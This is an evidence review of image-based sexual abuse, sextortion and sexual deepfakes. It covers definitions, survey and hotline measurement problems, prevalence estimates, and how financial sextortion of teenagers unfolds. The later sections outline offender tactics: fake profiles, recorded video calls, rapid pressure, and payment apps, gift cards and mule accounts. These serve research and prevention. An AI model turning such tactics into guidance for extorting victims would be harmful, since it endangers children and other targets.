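# Image-based sexual abuse, sextortion and sexual deepfakes: the evidence on harm to victims and on what helps

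## What is image-based sexual abuse, and how is its harm measured?

Image-based sexual abuse is making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of a person without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. The perpetrator may be a partner, a former partner, a classmate or a stranger, and the victim may be an adult or a child. The practice is older than the internet, but smartphones made sexual images easy to take and pass on, and AI tools can now produce them from ordinary photographs. Most of the laws are recent. England and Wales created an offence of disclosing private sexual images in 2015, and by early 2025 almost every US state had a law of some kind. Research on the harm is even more recent, and much of the disagreement in it comes from differences in what researchers count and how they count it.

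### The forms of the abuse

Non-consensual taking means photographing or filming someone sexually without permission, as when a man hides a phone in a bathroom to film a flatmate. Non-consensual sharing means passing on a sexual image without consent, even if the person in it posed willingly. For example, a boy might forward to a group chat a nude photograph his girlfriend sent only to him. Some perpetrators only threaten to share images, as when a man tells his former wife that he may post their old videos, without demanding anything.

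Sextortion is a threat to release sexual images of someone unless they pay, send more images or obey some other order. For example, a husband might warn his wife that he will send her employer the images if she files for divorce. Sextortion for money is called financial sextortion, and its typical perpetrator is a stranger who poses as a teenage girl, obtains a nude picture from a boy and then demands money from him. A sexual deepfake is a sexual image or video of a real person that someone has made or altered with AI. For example, a pupil might use a nudify tool to turn a holiday photograph of a clothed classmate into a fake nude.

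The largest multinational survey of adults roughly follows this division. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) asked 16,693 people in ten countries whether, since they turned 18, anyone had photographed or filmed them, digitally altered an image to show them nude, stolen such an image, threatened to show one, or shown one. The question about altered images covers crude photomontages as well as deepfakes. Umbach and colleagues also use "sextortion" for any threat to share an image, with or without a demand, so their figure for threats is not a figure for sextortion in the strict sense.

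Researchers disagree about what the term covers. *An Exploration of Victim Blaming and Bystander Intervention*, a recent scoping review, includes sending unsolicited sexual pictures, also known as cyberflashing. *Understanding and Combatting Youth Experiences of Image-Based Sexual Harassment and Abuse*, published by ASCL, a British association of school leaders, classes unwanted pictures and unwanted requests for pictures as harassment, and keeps "abuse" for recording, distribution and threats. A study that counts unsolicited pictures will find far more victims, with milder average harm, than one that leaves them out.

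### Why researchers dropped "revenge porn"

The older term "revenge porn" describes a man posting pictures of his former partner to punish her for leaving. McGlynn, Rackley and Houghton (2017), in *Beyond ‘Revenge Porn’*, argued that the term is both too narrow and too widely applied. It leaves out covert filming, fakes and extortion, yet journalists used it for the 2014 theft of celebrities' private photographs, which did not involve a former partner or revenge. McGlynn and Rackley had proposed "image-based sexual abuse" to cover all of these acts, drawing on the sociologist Liz Kelly's idea that forms of sexual violence blend into one another along a continuum.

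Motive also makes this abuse hard to define and measure. People share images as a joke, to show off, because they find the person attractive or because they see nothing wrong in it, according to research reviewed in *Nonconsensual Dissemination of Sexual Images Among Adolescents*. The paper also criticises the word "revenge" because it implies that the victim did something to deserve it. As first enacted, the 2015 English offence did not cover threats and required an intention to cause distress, so someone who shared images as a joke could fall outside it and any statistics based on it.

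### Terms for victims under 18

A sexual image of anyone under 18 is child sexual abuse material, even when the young person took it. Many treaties and statutes still use the older term, "child pornography". *Terminology Guidelines* (Greijer and Doek, 2025), which a working group of UN bodies, police agencies and charities approved, advises against that term because "pornography" suggests consenting adults. US legislation has begun to use "child sexual abuse material" instead. The 19th (2024), a news organisation, reported that Congress used the term in a law it passed that June.

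Greijer and Doek recommend "sexual extortion of children" over "sextortion", which they think trivialises the crime, although "sextortion" remains the usual word in research and official counts. They are wary of "non-consensual" for minors because it can suggest that a child could consent to exploitation, and of "self-generated" because it draws attention to who took the picture and away from any coercion. The worry has a practical basis, because prosecutors have charged children for sending pictures of themselves to someone they were dating.

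The terms also affect the counts. Forwarding a 16-year-old's intimate photograph is both non-consensual sharing and distribution of child sexual abuse material, and Rigotti and colleagues (2025), in *Overlapping Offences, Divergent Logics*, found that the national offences fit together inconsistently. Crime statistics in different countries can therefore record the same act as different offences.

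### Reports to hotlines and police

The biggest numbers in public debate come from the CyberTipline, the US reporting system for online child sexual exploitation, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). US law requires companies to report such material when they become aware of it. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) distinguishes between illegal incidents, those a platform detects, those it reports, and those that give police something new to act on. The headline total counts only reports, so it can rise or fall while the number of illegal incidents stays the same.

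Counts of reports and images do not show how many victims there are. Pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times in submissions over 20 years, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The centre finds copies by hash matching, which turns an image into a digital fingerprint, and it counted 13.9 million of the 29.4 million images that companies sent in 2025 as unique. Even unique images overstate the number of children, since one child may appear in hundreds. Only about 5,700 of the 21.3 million reports in 2025, or roughly one in 3,700, came directly from a victim.

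Report totals also depend on company practice. Reports fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and NCMEC (2025) attributed the fall partly to a new feature that lets platforms "bundle" many reports of one viral item. It also cited end-to-end encryption, which stops a platform from seeing what its users send, and weaker reporting by some companies. New laws can raise the totals. The REPORT Act of 2024 required platforms to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, which includes sextortion of minors. Platforms' trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, and NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* attributes the rise to the Act. A jump in enticement reports over the same years is therefore weak evidence that enticement itself became more common.

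Police figures miss people at an earlier point, because most victims never go to the police. Umbach and colleagues found that 38.8% of victims had reported to the police, an online safety agency or a platform, 14.3% had told only friends, family or someone else informally, 30.9% had told nobody, and 15.9% declined to answer. They state that 61.2% did not report formally, but that figure includes those who declined to answer. Among those who answered, the share is about 54%. Two earlier studies that they cite found that 44% of victims had told no one and that 73% had not turned to anyone for help. Victims who do report are probably not typical. Their most common motive was to get images taken down, while several people who stayed silent said that nothing had ever appeared online. Hotline and police data therefore over-represent cases in which images have already spread, and under-represent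 covert filming and cases involving only threats.

### Surveys

Surveys can reach victims who told nobody, but they miss those who do not know that an image exists. Umbach and colleagues suspect that this hides more women than men, since men sometimes share pictures of partners privately. Survey results also depend on how researchers define their categories. In *Prevalence of Online Sexual Offenses Against Children in the US*, an episode in which an adult forces a child to send a picture counts as non-consensual sexting, as self-produced child sexual abuse images and as online grooming. Each category is defensible, but adding them up would count the same child three times.

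Survey estimates of this abuse depend on how respondents are recruited. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, for example because researchers draw addresses at random from a complete list. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to answer questionnaires, usually for a small payment. Umbach and colleagues used opt-in panels run by the polling company YouGov, with quotas so that age, gender and region matched each country's population. Quotas and weights can correct the mix of those three traits, but not of traits that nobody measured, such as spending far more time online than average, which may well raise the chance of this abuse. Careless answering distorts estimates most when an experience is rare. If one respondent in a hundred ticks "yes" at random, something that happened to 1% of people will appear to have happened to 2%. Umbach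 and colleagues screened out bots and people who rushed, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Probability samples also have errors, mainly because some people refuse to take part, but those errors are easier to estimate.

Measured prevalence also depends on the period a survey asks about. Lifetime prevalence is the share of people who have ever had an experience, and past-year prevalence is the share who had it in the last twelve months. Asking about experiences "since the age of 18" is a lifetime question that leaves out childhood. A 60-year-old has had 42 years in which to become a victim and a 20-year-old only two, which makes the higher rates that Umbach and colleagues found among young people more striking. Lifetime figures respond slowly to change, because an incident from 2012 still counts in 2026. Past-year figures show trends better, but they need larger samples because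 they capture fewer cases.

### Clinical and interview studies

Researchers study how the abuse affects individuals by assessing patients with diagnostic interviews and symptom scales, or by talking to victims at length. For *Shattering Lives and Myths* (2019), McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 25 victim-survivors and more than 25 police officers, lawyers, policy-makers and support workers in 2018. These studies can show how one harm leads to another, such as when fear that strangers have seen a picture keeps someone from going out, and can reveal harms that questionnaires leave out. They cannot show how common those harms are, because people who volunteer for a long interview or seek treatment have usually suffered more than other victims.

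The survey by Umbach and colleagues included some people whom interview and clinic studies rarely reach. Its list of harms had no "no impact" option, but respondents could choose "other" and write their own answer. Of the 274 such answers that the researchers coded, 74% described no impact. Interviews may still be accurate about severe cases, but a percentage from a clinic sample describes only clinic patients.

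### From association to harm

Most of the surveys that link this abuse to mental illness are cross-sectional, meaning they measure everything at one time, so they cannot show which came first. Depression may follow the abuse, but it may also precede it if a lonely or depressed teenager is an easier target for a stranger who offers affection. Longitudinal studies follow the same people over months or years, so researchers can record symptoms before the abuse happens and check whether they worsen afterwards. These studies cost more, and some participants drop out, perhaps including the most distressed.

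Abuse that came before an illness did not necessarily cause it. A third factor may have made both more likely, which is called confounding. The main suspected confounder here is poly-victimisation, which means suffering several kinds of abuse. This is common; in Umbach and colleagues' data, about six in ten of those who reported any form of image-based abuse reported at least two. McGlynn, Rackley and Houghton note that domestic violence organisations describe threats to share images as part of a wider pattern of control by a partner.

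Comparing depression rates between victims of image-based abuse and other people can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose that image-based abuse does no harm, that physical abuse by a partner raises the rate of depression from 10% to 40%, and that 60% of image-abuse victims have been physically abused by a partner, against 10% of everyone else. Then 28% of image-abuse victims will be depressed, compared with 13% of other people. The victims' rate is more than double, but only because more of them have been physically abused.

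Researchers usually account for other abuse by comparing people with similar histories of it, either directly or through a statistical model. But some of the women in Umbach and colleagues' survey listed further abuse by the same perpetrator as a consequence of the image abuse, and a model that adjusts for that further abuse removes part of the harm it is meant to measure. Heavy adjustment may therefore make an estimate too low, although unadjusted estimates are often too high.

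### Odds ratios

Studies usually express the link between abuse and mental health as an odds ratio, partly because logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces one. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. The odds ratio is the odds among victims divided by the odds among non-victims. Readers often mistake it for a risk ratio, which is the percentage of victims with the outcome divided by the percentage of non-victims with it. When the outcome is common, the odds ratio is larger than the risk ratio.

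If 2% of non-victims have an outcome and the odds ratio for victims is 19, the odds are 2 to 98, or 0.0204, among non-victims and 19 times that, or 0.388, among victims. Dividing odds by one plus themselves converts them to a share, and 0.388 / 1.388 is 0.28. So about 28% of victims have the outcome, which is 14 times the risk among non-victims, not 19 times. For a given odds ratio, the size of this gap depends entirely on how common the outcome is among non-victims, as shown by applying the odds ratio of 19 to three rates among non-victims.

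| Non-victims with the outcome | Victims with the outcome | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 18.7 |
| 2% | 28% | 14.0 |
| 20% | 83% | 4.1 |

Umbach and colleagues converted their results to risk ratios, which are harder to misread than odds ratios. In their study, 38.5% of LGBTQ+ respondents had experienced the abuse, against 20.5% of others, a risk ratio of 1.88. The odds ratio from the same percentages is 2.4, which could be misreported as "more than twice as likely". When a study gives only an odds ratio adjusted for other factors, converting it to a risk ratio is approximate, because the share of non-victims with the outcome is usually an average over people whose other risks differ.

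## How many people experience it?

In 2021 surveys, about one in 13 young Australians and about one in 20 young Americans reported that someone had shared a sexual image of them without consent before they turned 18. These are among the most reliable estimates. Estimates for adults are higher and less certain, and the worldwide averages for children combine studies with very different results. Published rates for non-consensual sharing alone range from about 1% to above 20%, mostly because researchers ask different people different questions about different periods.

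### Children worldwide

In *Prevalence estimates and nature of online child sexual exploitation and abuse*, Fry, Krzeczkowska and colleagues (2025) carried out the first global meta-analysis on this subject, combining the results of many studies into an average. They searched in the six official UN languages for work published between January 2010 and September 2023, screened 28,208 titles and abstracts, and kept 86 publications covering 123 studies in 57 countries. Each study had to have at least 100 participants and a sample that represented the general population of a country or part of one. This excluded surveys of psychiatric patients, children in foster homes and other groups whose rates may not hold for everyone else. In most studies children answered for themselves, and in the rest adults looked back on childhood or parents answered. The fieldwork ran from 2006 to 2021, before generative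 image tools became widespread.

Fry and colleagues sorted the abuse into four categories and estimated the share of children who had experienced each in the past year:

- 12.6% for non-consensual taking, sharing of, or exposure to sexual images and videos
- 12.5% for online solicitation, which covers grooming, pressure to send images and unwanted sexual talk, from other young people as well as adults
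- 4.7% for online sexual exploitation, meaning sexual acts or images in exchange for money, gifts or something else the child needs
- 3.5% for sexual extortion

The 12.6% includes unwanted exposure to pornography, so a child who receives a link to a pornographic site counts alongside a child whose nude photograph is going round the school. Fry and colleagues give no separate figure for children whose own images someone took or shared. The rate of image-based sexual abuse in these studies must be lower than 12.6%, but nobody can tell from the pooled figure how much lower.

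### Why the total is smaller than its parts

The meta-analysis also estimates that 8.1% of children experienced at least one of the four categories in the past year, which is the source of the claim that one child in twelve suffers online sexual abuse each year. This is lower than the figure for solicitation alone. That would be impossible within a single survey, since everyone who experienced solicitation also experienced "any" abuse.

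These figures differ because they come from different sets of studies. Fry and colleagues calculated the overall figure of 8.1% only from the 15 studies that had asked the same children about at least three of the categories. The 12.6% rests on 73 studies and the 12.5% on 50. Most of the 15 come from South-East Asia, where the average was 4.9%, and eastern sub-Saharan Africa, where it was 10.4%. The 73 include many from Europe, where rates in the image category were far higher (24.3% in Central Europe and 18.1% in Western Europe, against 3.4% in South-East Asia). The 8.1% therefore mainly describes two regions and is weak evidence about rates elsewhere. Data from South Asia, North Africa and the Middle East are scarce or missing.

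The same mixing also makes the past-year average in the image category (12.6%) oddly higher than the average for the whole of childhood (4.0%). Fry and colleagues suggest that the childhood figure is low because some of the childhood studies questioned adults, who grew up with less access to the internet.

### What the heterogeneity means

Heterogeneity is variation between studies beyond what chance would produce. The usual measure, I², is the percentage of the variation that reflects real differences between studies, whether in the children, the questions or the methods. For the 12.6% estimate, I² is 99.5%, so chance explains almost none of the variation. I² does not show how far apart the studies' results are, and with large samples it can approach 100% even when the results differ only modestly.

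The prediction interval, the range in which the true rate in a new, similar study would probably fall, is more useful here. For the image category, it runs from 1.1% to 65.2%. The confidence interval, 9.7% to 16.2%, describes only how precisely the researchers know the average.

The prediction interval is wide because the true rates appear to vary greatly between studies. Fry and colleagues assume that these rates follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, and they estimate its variance at 1.64, which makes its standard deviation 1.28. The average rate of 12.6% corresponds to log odds of -1.94. Two standard deviations below that is -4.50, or a rate of 1.1%, and two above is 0.62, or 65%. A government that wants to know the rate in its own country therefore learns very little from the average and needs its own survey.

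### Young people in Australia and the United States

Interviewers for the Australian Child Maltreatment Study called randomly generated mobile numbers between April and October 2021 and questioned 8,503 people, including 3,500 aged 16 to 24. They asked the younger group whether anyone had used the internet or a phone to share sexual images of them without consent before they were 18. *Prevalence and characteristics of online child sexual victimization* (Walsh, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7.6% said yes, with a confidence interval of 6.6% to 8.6%. The rate was 10.9% for girls and 3.8% for boys. It was 19.8% for young people of other gender identities, but there were only 90 of them, so the true figure could be from about 12% to 31%.

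Half of the victims were 15 or older the first time it happened, and 8.7% were 11 or younger. For 39% it happened once. The perpetrators were mostly other teenagers. Of the victims, 48.8% said the perpetrator was an adolescent they knew but had never dated, 23.4% said it was a current or former boyfriend or girlfriend, and 10.4% said it was an adult stranger. In contrast, of the 17.7% of respondents who said an adult had asked them online to talk about sex or send sexual images, 86.7% said the adult was a stranger.

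The 7.6% covers only one act. Interviewers did not ask about secret filming, threats or fake images, so the share who had suffered any image-based sexual abuse is at least as high and probably higher. The figure may also be too low because 377 respondents were only 16 or 17 and could still be victimised before turning 18, and because some victims will not have wanted to tell an interviewer on the phone.

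The nearest American equivalent is *Prevalence of Online Sexual Offenses Against Children in the US*, by Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn of the University of New Hampshire. In late 2021 they surveyed 2,639 people aged 18 to 28 from a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits by random selection of postal addresses. Their question was almost the same as the Australian one, and 4.9% of respondents said an image had been shared without their consent before they were 18. Separately, 2.0% said someone had taken or made a sexual image of them without permission, and 3.5% said someone had threatened to share an image unless the respondent did something.

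Finkelhor and his co-authors also combined their questions into broader categories. One of these, image-based sexual abuse, had affected 11.0% of respondents (16.3% of women and 5.4% of men). It includes images that a young person willingly exchanged with someone at least five years older, and images they sold, so it is broader than what most surveys of adults measure. When the researchers counted only images taken or shared to hurt the victim, the rate was 3.1%. Threats, force or strong pressure to provide an image had affected 10.3% of respondents, but only 1.6% had provided one as a result.

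Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the Australian and American rates for sharing, since the American confidence interval is roughly 3.7% to 6.1%. The abuse may be more common in Australia, but the respondents' ages may also explain some of the difference. The American respondents were up to 28 years old, and a 28-year-old in 2021 was 15 in about 2008, when few teenagers had smartphones. The American survey also had a low response rate, which random recruitment does not fix. Only 20% of the panel members whom Ipsos invited took part, and the response rate was 1% once refusals to join the panel are included. Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn regard this as normal for modern surveys. Their weights correct for age, income, education and similar traits, but not for other differences between people who took part and people who didn't.

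Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn (2024), in *The prevalence of child sexual abuse with online sexual abuse added*, found that adding online offences to the standard questions raised the overall rate of child sexual abuse from 13.5% to 21.7%, and from 19.8% to 31.6% among women. About 8% of the sample had therefore suffered online abuse but none of the abuse that the standard questions cover. Non-consensual sharing of images added the most to the rate.

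### Adults

Two large surveys cover adults in several countries. Umbach and colleagues put their five questions to at least 1,600 people in each of ten countries in mid-2023. Powell, Scott and colleagues surveyed 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in 2019 for *A multi-country study of image-based sexual abuse*. They asked 30 questions about whether anyone had taken, shared or threatened to share a sexual image of the respondent, with each act asked about separately for ten descriptions of the image's content. Both teams used opt-in panels with quotas.

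| | Umbach and colleagues | Powell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | 18 and over | 16 to 64 |
| Period | since age 18 | since age 16 |
| Any form | 22.6% | 37.7% |
| Image taken | 14.2% | 33.2% |
| Image shared | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Threat to share | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| Any form, women | 22.3% | 38.1% |
| Any form, men | 22.7% | 37.4% |
| Any form, sexual minorities | 38.5% | 56.4% |
| Any form, others | 20.5% | 35.4% |

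The 22.6% is an average weighted by population, so the United States (24.2%) and Mexico (29.8%) pull it up. A plain average of the ten countries is 19.5%. Australia's rate was also high, at 24.5%, and the other seven ranged from 13.6% in Poland to 18.8% in South Korea. Umbach and colleagues suggest that more relaxed attitudes to nudity may make sexual images less useful as weapons in Europe. They found no link between a country's rate and its ranking on international measures of gender inequality.

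About a third of people under 35 reported some form of the abuse, with the same rate at 18 to 24 as at 25 to 34. The rate was 19.7% among those aged 35 to 49 and about 13% among those over 50. Sexual minorities reported more abuse in both surveys, and in the ten-country survey the rate was nearly the same for sexual minority men and women. Powell and colleagues also found a rate of 59.3% among people who need help with everyday movement or communication, compared with 31.6% among others.

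Both surveys found no overall difference between men and women, whereas girls were two to three times as likely as boys to report the abuse in the Australian and American surveys of childhood. The gap may narrow in adulthood, or women may be less likely than men to know that the images exist. The method could also be responsible, because the surveys of childhood recruited people at random and the surveys of adults used opt-in panels. Careless "yes" answers add about the same number of percentage points to each sex's rate, which shrinks the ratio between them. The difference between the sexes also varies by country. In South Korea 24.0% of women and 13.6% of men reported abuse, although Umbach and colleagues suspect that some respondents there did not report it because the subject is taboo. In Belgium men reported more than women.

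### Why the rates differ so much

Both adult surveys covered Australia. Powell and colleagues found that 35.2% of Australians had experienced some form of the abuse by 2019, and Umbach and colleagues found 24.5% in 2023. A lifetime rate can hardly fall by nearly a third in four years. Umbach and colleagues included people over 64, who report less abuse, but the number of questions probably matters more. People recall more incidents when asked thirty detailed questions than when asked five general ones, but they also have more chances to tick "yes" by mistake. If every respondent had a 1% chance of a mistaken "yes" on each question, independently, 26% of people who had never been victims would be counted as victims after 30 questions, and only 5% after five. In practice, mistakes cluster among a few careless respondents, so the true inflation is much smaller.

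The 2019 data show a possible sign of such clustering. Of the 1,142 people who reported a threat to share an image, 862 also reported both the taking and the sharing of images. This pattern could reflect severe abuse, in which a perpetrator films, threatens and then publishes, or respondents who tick "yes" to every question.

The gap between Powell's survey and one of Spanish students is much wider. *Victimization as a Result of Non-Consensual Dissemination of Sexting and Psychopathology Correlates* (Gassó, Mueller-Johnson and Gómez-Durán, 2021) found that 3.1% of the students had experienced non-consensual sharing, compared with 20.9% in Powell's survey. Three differences in design could explain the gap.

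Gassó and colleagues used a single item on the sharing of sexual content, while Powell and colleagues asked about ten kinds of image. Gassó's respondents were 1,370 students who volunteered after their lecturers passed on the survey link. About three-quarters were women, most were in their early twenties, and they reported on the past year. Powell's respondents came from a commercial panel, with quotas to match the population by age and gender. They were 39 on average and reported on everything since they were 16, or about 23 years on average.

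The recall period alone could explain the whole gap. If 3.1% of people became victims each year, and everyone faced the same risk, the share who had ever been victims would pass 20.9% in less than eight years. The actual share grows more slowly, because the same people are often abused again and the risk falls with age. The age difference should make the gap smaller, since students are in the high-risk years and should report more recent abuse than a sample of all adults. Wording and the recall period therefore probably explain most of the gap, though no one can say exactly how much each contributes.

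The lowest and highest published rates also come from very different groups. Powell and colleagues trace the lowest, 1.1%, to a study of Spanish adults and the highest, 24.1%, to a study of adolescents in Massachusetts. Broader definitions widen the range further. *Adolescent Cyberviolence in South Korea*, a 2026 study, cites rates of online sexual abuse among adolescents from 5.8% to 51.3%. Researchers don't share a tested set of questions either. According to *Measuring Technology-Facilitated Sexual Violence and Abuse*, a 2026 scoping review, only six of 30 studies on image-based sexual abuse used a validated measure, and at least one of those measures covers attitudes to the abuse, not experience of it.

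### Which estimates deserve most weight

For non-consensual sharing in childhood, the Australian figure of 7.6% deserves the most weight because it comes from a random-dialling survey with a precise question and a sample large enough to give a narrow margin of error. The American figure of 4.9% comes second, because that survey's question was equally clear but its response rate was very low. Together they suggest a rate of about 5% to 8% in rich English-speaking countries for people who were teenagers before 2021, with girls at much higher risk than boys. Applying that range to other parts of the world would be a guess.

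The studies that Fry and colleagues combined disagree widely, so their global averages are weak evidence of how many children are victims. Their 3.5% estimate for sexual extortion comes from 12 studies, 11 of them from South-East Asia and eastern sub-Saharan Africa.

For adults, Umbach and colleagues' estimate of 22.6% is more credible than Powell's 37.7%, because fewer questions leave less room for error and the sample covers all adult ages. It may still be too high, since earlier surveys found lower rates of non-consensual sharing. Umbach and colleagues found rates of 14.0% in the United States and 15.9% in Australia, compared with 8.0% and 11.0% in earlier surveys that they cite. They think the abuse may have increased, especially as people spent more time online during the pandemic, but differences between the samples could also explain the rise. Comparisons between groups within one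 survey are more reliable than its totals. Both multinational surveys found a higher risk for young adults and sexual minorities, and errors in the totals are unlikely to have created that pattern.

Some samples cannot be used to estimate prevalence. *Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, a study of why young Americans tell nobody about such abuse, recruited people through Facebook and Instagram adverts and selected those likely to have experienced it. This is a sensible way to study victims, but the share of victims in the sample reflects the selection.

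Recent figures for teenagers are harder to find, because surveys of young adults look back several years. The eSafety Commissioner's *Predictors of online child sexual exploitation through image-sharing* reports that 11% of 1,349 Australians aged 14 to 17 had faced pressure to send sexual images in the previous year, but that survey also dates from 2021. Cubitt and colleagues (2026), in *AI and non-AI facilitated online child sexual victimisation*, have since surveyed Australian adolescents about abuse with and without AI. The Australian government also plans a second wave of the Child Maltreatment Study, according to *Child sexual abuse*, a page from AIHW, the national health statistics agency. If interviewers repeat the 2021 question about non-consensual sharing, the answers will show whether it has become more common.

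## How does sextortion work, and whom does it hit?

Sextortion covers two crimes that differ in offenders, victims and speed. In the older crime, the offender wants more sexual images, sex or control over the victim, and is often someone the victim knows. In financial sextortion, the offender wants money and is usually a stranger, often working with others from abroad. Girls suffer the first kind more often and boys aged 14 to 17 the second, but the two overlap more than most accounts suggest.

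### Sextortion for images or control

The most detailed recent data on both kinds come from Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025). Thorn, a US non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 online in autumn 2024. Of these, 285 said that before they turned 18 someone had threatened to share a sexual image of them, real or fake, to make them do something. Just over half of these victims were 13 to 15 when this first happened, and about one in six were 12 or younger.

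An offender can make several demands, so the shares in each column add up to more than 100%.

| Demand | All victims | Girls and women | Boys and men | Offender known offline | Offender known only online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sexual images of the victim | 39% | 43% | 29% | 41% | 38% |
| Meeting in person | 31% | 39% | 24% | 33% | 30% |
| Staying in or returning to a relationship | 25% | 21% | 23% | 36% | 19% |
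| Money | 22% | 13% | 36% | 17% | 25% |
| Sexual images of someone else | 17% | 18% | 19% | 26% | 11% |

Just over a third of victims (36%) knew the offender offline. About half of this group said the offender was a current or former partner, nearly as many said a friend or someone from school, 10% said an adult friend of the family and 6% said a relative. Boys were as likely as girls to know the offender, so the usual picture of girls blackmailed by men they know and boys by strangers fits the demands better than the relationships. By the table's percentages, people the victim knew made a little over a quarter of the money demands.

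Victims' descriptions of offenders they never met are less reliable. Of all victims, 44% thought the offender was an adult, 38% thought it was another minor and 19% did not know. Three-quarters of girls described a male offender, while 43% of boys described a male and 38% a female. But 45% of victims who knew the offender only online suspected a false identity, so some of the offenders boys described as female were probably men with fake profiles.

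A smaller group of offenders wants to degrade the victim. *Protecting Our Children Online Against the Evolving Offender* (Coffren, 2025), testimony to a US Senate committee by the head of NCMEC's child exploitation division, describes online groups that use sexual images and other threats to make children hurt themselves or others. Coffren reported that 84% of these victims were girls. NCMEC received more than 3,000 reports of this abuse in 2025, far fewer than for financial sextortion.

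### How a financial case unfolds

Financial sextortion usually begins on social media, where a stranger contacts a boy from a fake profile that may appear to share friends with him. The conversation turns sexual, and the stranger persuades him to send a nude picture or join a sexual video call, which the stranger records. The stranger then demands money almost immediately and threatens to release the images, according to *A web of deceit* (2024), a briefing from WeProtect Global Alliance, an international coalition against online child abuse.

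The offender then tries to keep the boy from thinking or asking for help. Coffren describes offenders sending dozens of messages in less than an hour, setting deadlines, and sharing details about the boy's friends and family that show whom they could contact. She says cases often run their course very quickly, sometimes within hours. According to NCMEC (2026), offenders also tend to move the conversation early from the platform where they met the boy to a private or encrypted app, which makes it harder for companies and police to connect related cases.

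Thorn's survey also found that threats came sooner from people the victim knew only online than from people the victim knew offline. Among victims who had knowingly sent an image to someone they knew only online, 29% received the first threat within a day and three-quarters within a month. Among those who knew the offender offline, 7% received it within a day and half within a month. The two groups had only 56 and 65 victims, and they included both financial and other cases. Threats probably come faster in financial cases alone.

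People can be sextorted without having sent a picture. In Thorn's survey, 44% of victims said they had knowingly shared the image, whether freely or under pressure. In answer to a separate question about how the offender got the images, 44% said the offender had recorded or screenshotted them without consent. The two groups overlap, because a screenshot of a disappearing message captures a picture that the victim chose to send. Of all victims, 32% had disappearing messages screenshotted and 20% were covertly recorded by webcam. In 23% of cases the offender used a picture of someone else and threatened to say it was the victim, and in 13% the offender had made a sexual deepfake. Advice that only warns teenagers against sending nudes would therefore not have protected many of these victims.

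### Where the offenders work and how they collect the money

The Associated Press (AP) and the US documentary series FRONTLINE traced one case from victim to offender. FRONTLINE's *A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026) describes how reporters met Ayomide, a Nigerian student in his early twenties, who showed them his chats with a Canadian boy. According to NigerianEye's *How Nigerian student reportedly blackmailed Canadian teen with unclad photos* (2026), which relays AP's reporting, he had posed as a young woman on TikTok, followed hundreds of foreign men and boys, and started conversations with those who followed him back. He was training as a barber while studying for a computer science degree, and said he would rather cut hair but could not earn enough from it.

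Ayomide learned the method from friends. Others join what Nigerians call "Hustle Kingdoms", groups of young men living and working together under an experienced scammer who takes a share of their earnings. FRONTLINE also describes universities as training grounds. More than 90% of Nigerian workers lack a stable, formal job, and songs and videos celebrate online fraud as a quick way to get rich. The International Justice Mission, a non-profit, has also traced reports of child sextortion to organised-crime scam compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar.

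These interviews show how some offenders work, but not what share work this way. The best source for that is Thorn and NCMEC's *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024), an analysis of CyberTipline reports. According to the news site Pluboard (2025), it linked 47% of the reports to Nigeria or Ivory Coast, and smaller numbers to the United States, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and India. US prosecutors have also brought cases against men from Nigeria and Ivory Coast. But platforms can only report a location they can detect, so an offender who hides it well will not appear under any country.

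Offenders collect money from teenagers in other countries through American payment services and "money mules", people or accounts that receive stolen money and pass it on. Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* (2026), an AP story, reports that Nigerian offenders used PayPal mule accounts and gift cards to move money across borders quickly. AP identified three such accounts, which PayPal said it had deleted shortly after they were created. In Thorn's survey, 79% of the 60 victims who faced a demand for money said the offender wanted it through a payment app, 23% through gift cards and 20% in cryptocurrency. Thorn also found that payment apps and gift cards were common in the CyberTipline reports.

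### What happens when victims give in

Many victims comply with at least one demand. In Thorn's survey, 18% sent more sexual images of themselves, 14% stayed in or returned to a relationship, 14% met the offender in person, 10% sent sexual images of someone else and 7% paid. Girls and women were about twice as likely as boys and men to send more images (23% compared with 11%), and children aged 12 or younger were more likely to comply than those aged 16 or 17. Some victims also harmed themselves.

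Victims comply more often with demands for images than with demands for money. Of all victims, 39% faced a demand for more images and 18% sent some, which is nearly half of those asked if everyone who sent images had first received a demand for them. For money, 22% faced a demand and 7% paid, or about a third. Similarly, in the CyberTipline analysis, 38% of the reports that described the effect on the victim mentioned a payment.

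Paying often does not end the blackmail. When the Canadian boy sent $500 and asked whether they were done, Ayomide demanded more, and the boy eventually paid nearly $2,000. Ayomide told AP that he kept asking because he needed the money. In the CyberTipline analysis, 27% of victims said the extortion had continued. NCMEC tells children that paying rarely stops a blackmailer, which fits the offender's incentives, since a first payment shows that the victim is frightened and has money. How often paying fails is uncertain, though, because victims whose blackmailers disappeared after a payment have little reason to contact a hotline. Thorn published no comparison of outcomes for victims who complied and those who refused.

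Thorn asked victims whether offenders had carried out their threats, and 17% knew that they had. The rate was 33% when the victim knew the offender offline and 8% when they had met only online. The rates for sharing images or personal information were 24% and 6%. A stranger loses his hold over the victim once he releases the pictures, but a former boyfriend may want to humiliate the victim. Victims do not always find out, especially when the offender is abroad, so the figures for strangers may be too low. They still suggest that most strangers who threaten to release pictures do not do so, though a teenager facing such a threat has no way of knowing this.

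### The CyberTipline count and the REPORT Act

NCMEC began counting financial sextortion separately in 2022 and received 10,731 reports that year. Reports rose to 26,718 in 2023, according to NCMEC's *Where is Sextortion Happening?* (2024), then to more than 36,000 in 2024 and more than 50,000 in 2025. The 2026 count had passed 40,000 by August, according to FRONTLINE.

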